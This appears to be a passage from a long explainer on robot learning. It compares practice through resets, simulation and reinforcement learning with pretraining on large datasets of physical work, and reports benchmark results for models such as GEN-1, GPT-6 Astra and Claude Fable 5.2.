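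Building a good reset is worth considerable effort. Li and colleagues describe a simulated benchmark, Embodied First Exam, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot using only its sensors. It succeeded in 28% of tests without resets and 53% when it could return to saved states without limit. In about two thirds of the successes with resets, it started from a saved state, so it didn't have to repeat the earlier steps. On a real robot, a reset program like ENPIRE's is only a slow substitute for saved states.

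RESET, by Sun and colleagues, avoids most of this physical work because it gets both its simulation and its success test from one demonstration. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) also moves most of the practice into simulation. It shares a senior researcher with ENPIRE, which it describes as dependent on "carefully engineered physical harnesses". Its agent builds a rough simulation from a photograph and a description of the objects, then invents its own practice tasks. After each real attempt, the agent corrects the simulation and tests several possible repairs there before using the robot again.

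SimEX needed about 10 minutes of robot time per task for folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates. It succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials, while the best alternative method succeeded in 3. A person still has to set up and watch the robot, but can do so in one short session. Other researchers still have robots practise directly on hardware. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes a system from November whose agents write robot programs, refine them through real attempts and save useful skills for later tasks. It averaged 91.1% success on eight real tasks.

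### What feedback and training add

All of ENPIRE's agents received feedback from the robot, so the results don't show how much the feedback contributed. *CaP-X*, a March 2026 project by some of the same researchers, measured this more directly. Twelve language models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube or inserting a peg. The models did best when people gave them ready-made functions for complicated actions, and they succeeded less often as the functions became more basic. With basic functions and one attempt at writing each program, no model matched the researchers' own programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

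Most models improved when they could read a program's output and error messages and write another program to continue from where the robot had stopped. Adding camera images to this text made the results worse. The best feedback came from a separate model that described in words what had changed since the previous image. An agent that combined these descriptions with a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs per turn matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. However, the agent had several turns to correct its mistakes, while the human-written programs ran only once.

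Newer models make better use of images, as Codex did in the Push-T experiment. In SEAR, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on real tasks when it wrote a program in advance and 88.0% when it worked live, looking at new images and choosing each movement in turn. It noticed and corrected a mistake in at least 9 of 25 test runs. This is strong evidence that live feedback can help a fixed model control a robot, but a typical live run took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for a program written in advance. Fable 5.1 gained nothing from working live, largely because it wrote scripts to control the robot anyway.

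*CaP-X* also tested whether feedback can improve the model itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, with GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero. The model wrote robot programs, and the simulator rewarded those that completed the task. The programs received the exact positions of objects during training but relied on cameras during testing. If training had used camera-based estimates, a correct program could have failed because the software misjudged an object's position, and the model would have learned to avoid good code.

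| Success rate | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Each test on the real robot had only 25 trials, so the 84% success rate for lifting a cube is compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 94%. The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance. It carried over from simulation because the model had learned to combine functions for recognising and moving objects, and the same functions were available on the real robot. These functions handled the details of seeing and moving, which usually cause the sim-to-real gap. Training also made the model's programs more likely to run without errors, so part of the improvement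 came from better coding rather than better decisions about how to move the robot.

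## Robot models trained on more data: the rival route

π\*0.6 and ENPIRE improve robots through practice. Other developers think robots mainly lack data, and that a model pretrained on enough physical work will need little practice to learn a new job. In a Berkeley dissertation, Fu explains why robots have gained less from scale than language models have. Recordings are expensive to collect, they belong to particular hardware and surroundings, and pretraining needs enormous amounts of them. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor".

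### How much robot data exists

OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Potter cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. People wrote that text for their own reasons, but developers have to make most recordings of physical work themselves. The Californian company Generalist says it has the largest collection of such recordings. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, gives the collection's size as 270,000 hours of handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. By April 2026, the collection had passed 500,000 hours.

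Reading time gives a rough way to compare tokens with hours. The table assumes a person who reads 250 words a minute without a break, and tokens that average three quarters of a word.

| Data | Amount | Time to read or watch |
|---|---|---|
| All good, accessible text | 300 trillion tokens | 1.7 million years |
| A large language model today | About 30 trillion tokens | 170,000 years |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 1,700 years |
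| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | 57 years |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 years |

An hour of camera images and hand movements contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Measured in hours, with text counted by reading time, Generalist has about a thirtieth of the data GPT-3 had. It was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that rate it would need another 28 years to match GPT-3.

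The most direct way to collect robot data is to record an operator steering a robot by remote control. The recordings match what the robot can do, but each hour of recording requires both a robot and a person. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Generalist collects training data without a robot by using "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that record images and small movements while people work. The wearers can feel the objects and move at a natural speed. Video from a head-mounted camera is even easier to collect, but it doesn't record how hard the person is gripping or what commands would make a robot do the same.

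Robots already at work, such as Ambi's parcel sorters, also produce data. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, points out that robots on factory floors collect data about their sites that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

### What Generalist gained from more data

To measure the value of data, Generalist pretrained copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of it. It then trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food, and measured how badly the model predicted the next movement. The error *L* followed a power law,

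*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α,

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences, and *D*_c and α are constants fitted to the results. A law like this lets a company estimate in advance what more data will buy. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much. The model also has to be large enough. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve.

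The gains carried over to real robots in Generalist's blind comparisons. More pretraining raised the average success rate when each model had only 5.6 hours of task data. The best models still needed more than 550 hours of task data and the full pretraining set.

GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026, needs about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist pretrained the base model on data from people with wearable devices and used no robot data. The company published success rates for three tasks.

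| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 had each taken about 34. In longer runs, it folded 200 boxes and packed 1,800 blocks without anyone stepping in. If every attempt succeeded and Generalist didn't pick its best runs, these results would rule out failure rates above about 1.5% for the boxes and 0.2% for the blocks.

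The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because Generalist compared GEN-0 with the same kind of model without pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data and computing but Generalist also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new software around the model. Generalist says "system" is a more accurate term for GEN-1 than "model".

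The Robot Report attributes all of these results to Generalist, the company selling the system. It also reports that Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99%. An academic study by Ai, Dai and colleagues supports the general idea, but it examined the variety of robots rather than hours of data. They trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, and it then controlled real robots without further training.

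### What GPT-6 Astra was trained on and can do

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, controls robots, although OpenAI did not present it as a robot model. The main text of the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research. It covers computer use, coding, science and security, but includes no robot benchmark or description of robot data. Vedder reports that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind whose pretraining included predicting both human-viewpoint recordings and remote-control data. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, instead describes Astra as working without special robot training. If Vedder is right, which the announcement neither confirms nor rules out, Astra is partly a success for training on robot data.

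Robocurve, a Y Combinator-backed start-up that specialises in testing AI on robots, independently tested Astra on two tasks. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts and fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary control software worked out how to move the joints.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a study for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) compared three ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the model Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it worked from camera images and chose the movements itself, while conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. When Astra had only a written description of the scene and had to choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. The same model can therefore perform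 well or very poorly depending on the information it receives and the actions available to it.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts per model, chance can't explain that difference. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Models had failed to spread out the shirt in all 143 earlier attempts.

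Speed is a more serious problem. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make one decision, and that putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. A loading step on a BMW production line lasts 37 seconds, long enough for Astra to make just under two decisions. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, and Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who objects that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is too big to run on the robot itself, so the robot would be stuck if its internet connection failed.

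One answer is to use the slow model before the robot starts work. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes control programs that a team developed with Claude Opus 5.5. The programs succeeded in 92% of trials on eight real tasks, and no language model ran during the trials.

OpenAI is betting on general models. In November 2026, it broke up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into other groups, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) also reports. In an Nvidia study that O'Shei mentions, an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of simulated tasks, while specialised robot models reached 51.0%. O'Shei doubts that such scores will hold up in real workplaces. Simulation can still help compare robot policies, since Nvidia finds that they rank in much the same order on its RoboLab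 benchmark as in the real-world RoboArena tests. However, a policy can rank well and still be too slow or unreliable for a factory.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on a simulated humanoid

In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic found that earlier Claude models completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when they chose each movement of a robot arm's gripper. The models did far better when they supervised a policy already trained on robot data, though usually not as well as that policy did alone.

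Claude Fable 5.2 came out four months later. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested it on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
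| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The score gives credit for partial progress. Astra's lead over Fable is probably not due to chance, but the gap between Fable and Sol could easily be. Every model walked the robot to its goal without trouble, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Across all the models, only 5 of 90 attempts to load a dishwasher succeeded, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. π0.7, a model trained on robot data, folds real laundry, so general models have not made such data unnecessary.

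Robot performance across benchmarks is still rising quickly. Playground has followed five robot benchmarks since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to late November 2026. Playground attributes the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

But knowledge from text doesn't automatically carry over to a robot's surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

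### Can other data stand in for robot data?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that simulation, human video or hand-held grippers can replace data from real robots. His essay *Sporks of AGI* compares these substitutes to a spork, which works as both a spoon and a fork but not very well as either. A substitute helps only where it resembles the real robot. A more capable model is better at distinguishing the two, so it may carry over less of what it learns from the substitute. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but that also removes information it could have used. Levine therefore sees substitutes as a supplement to real data.

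His readers disagreed about how widely this objection applies. One replied to his tennis comparison that players build most of their skill through drills and then need only some matches against real opponents. Another suggested that varying a simulation enough would weaken the objection, and that simulations might improve faster than models learn to distinguish them from reality. A third argued that for robots with human-like hands, video of people is a closer match than data from a robot with a simple gripper.

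GEN-1 supports the tennis player's reply, at least for simple tasks. The model learned mostly from half a million hours of human work, and one hour of robot data adapted it to the robot's body. But it still needed that hour and also learned from the robot's own experience, so the result doesn't refute Levine.

Another reader asked whether remote-control recordings are the gold standard, since a robot trained on them works the way its operator did. The reader wondered whether the best data would instead come from robots' own practice, either through reinforcement learning on real robots or from successful attempts by robots already at work.

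### Data as a starting point for practice

These results weaken the claim that robots must practise on real hardware to become competent. GEN-0 achieved a lot by learning from recordings, and general models improved rapidly in late 2026 with no known practice on real robots. But they did practise in another way, since OpenAI trained Astra with reinforcement learning, much of it presumably on digital tasks.

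The same results make practice more attractive. Without pretraining, Generalist's model succeeded at servicing a vacuum cleaner 2% of the time. At two minutes per attempt, a robot would need 100 minutes on average to produce one success to learn from. GEN-0, which succeeded 50% of the time, would need four minutes. Generalist also found that some mixtures of data produce models that predict the next movement less accurately but generate a wider range of plausible movements, which can help reinforcement learning later.

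Better weights also help a model use feedback during a task. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that most Claude models did about equally well on their first try, but newer ones improved much more on later tries. Astra can also give other models feedback. When it checked the movements that a specialised robot model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% with no new data or training, according to 数智前线. The rate is still low, but the improvement suggests that general models could take over some of the judging that people did for π\*0.6.

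Practice probably matters most for the last few percentage points of reliability. Under a power law, each improvement takes more data than the last, and most of the new recordings will show things the robot can already do, whereas practice concentrates on the robot's own failures. Generalist could test this by publishing GEN-1's success rates before reinforcement learning. Rates already close to 99% would mean that recordings alone are enough for tasks like folding boxes, while rates closer to GEN-0's 64% would make Generalist's own best model evidence for practice.
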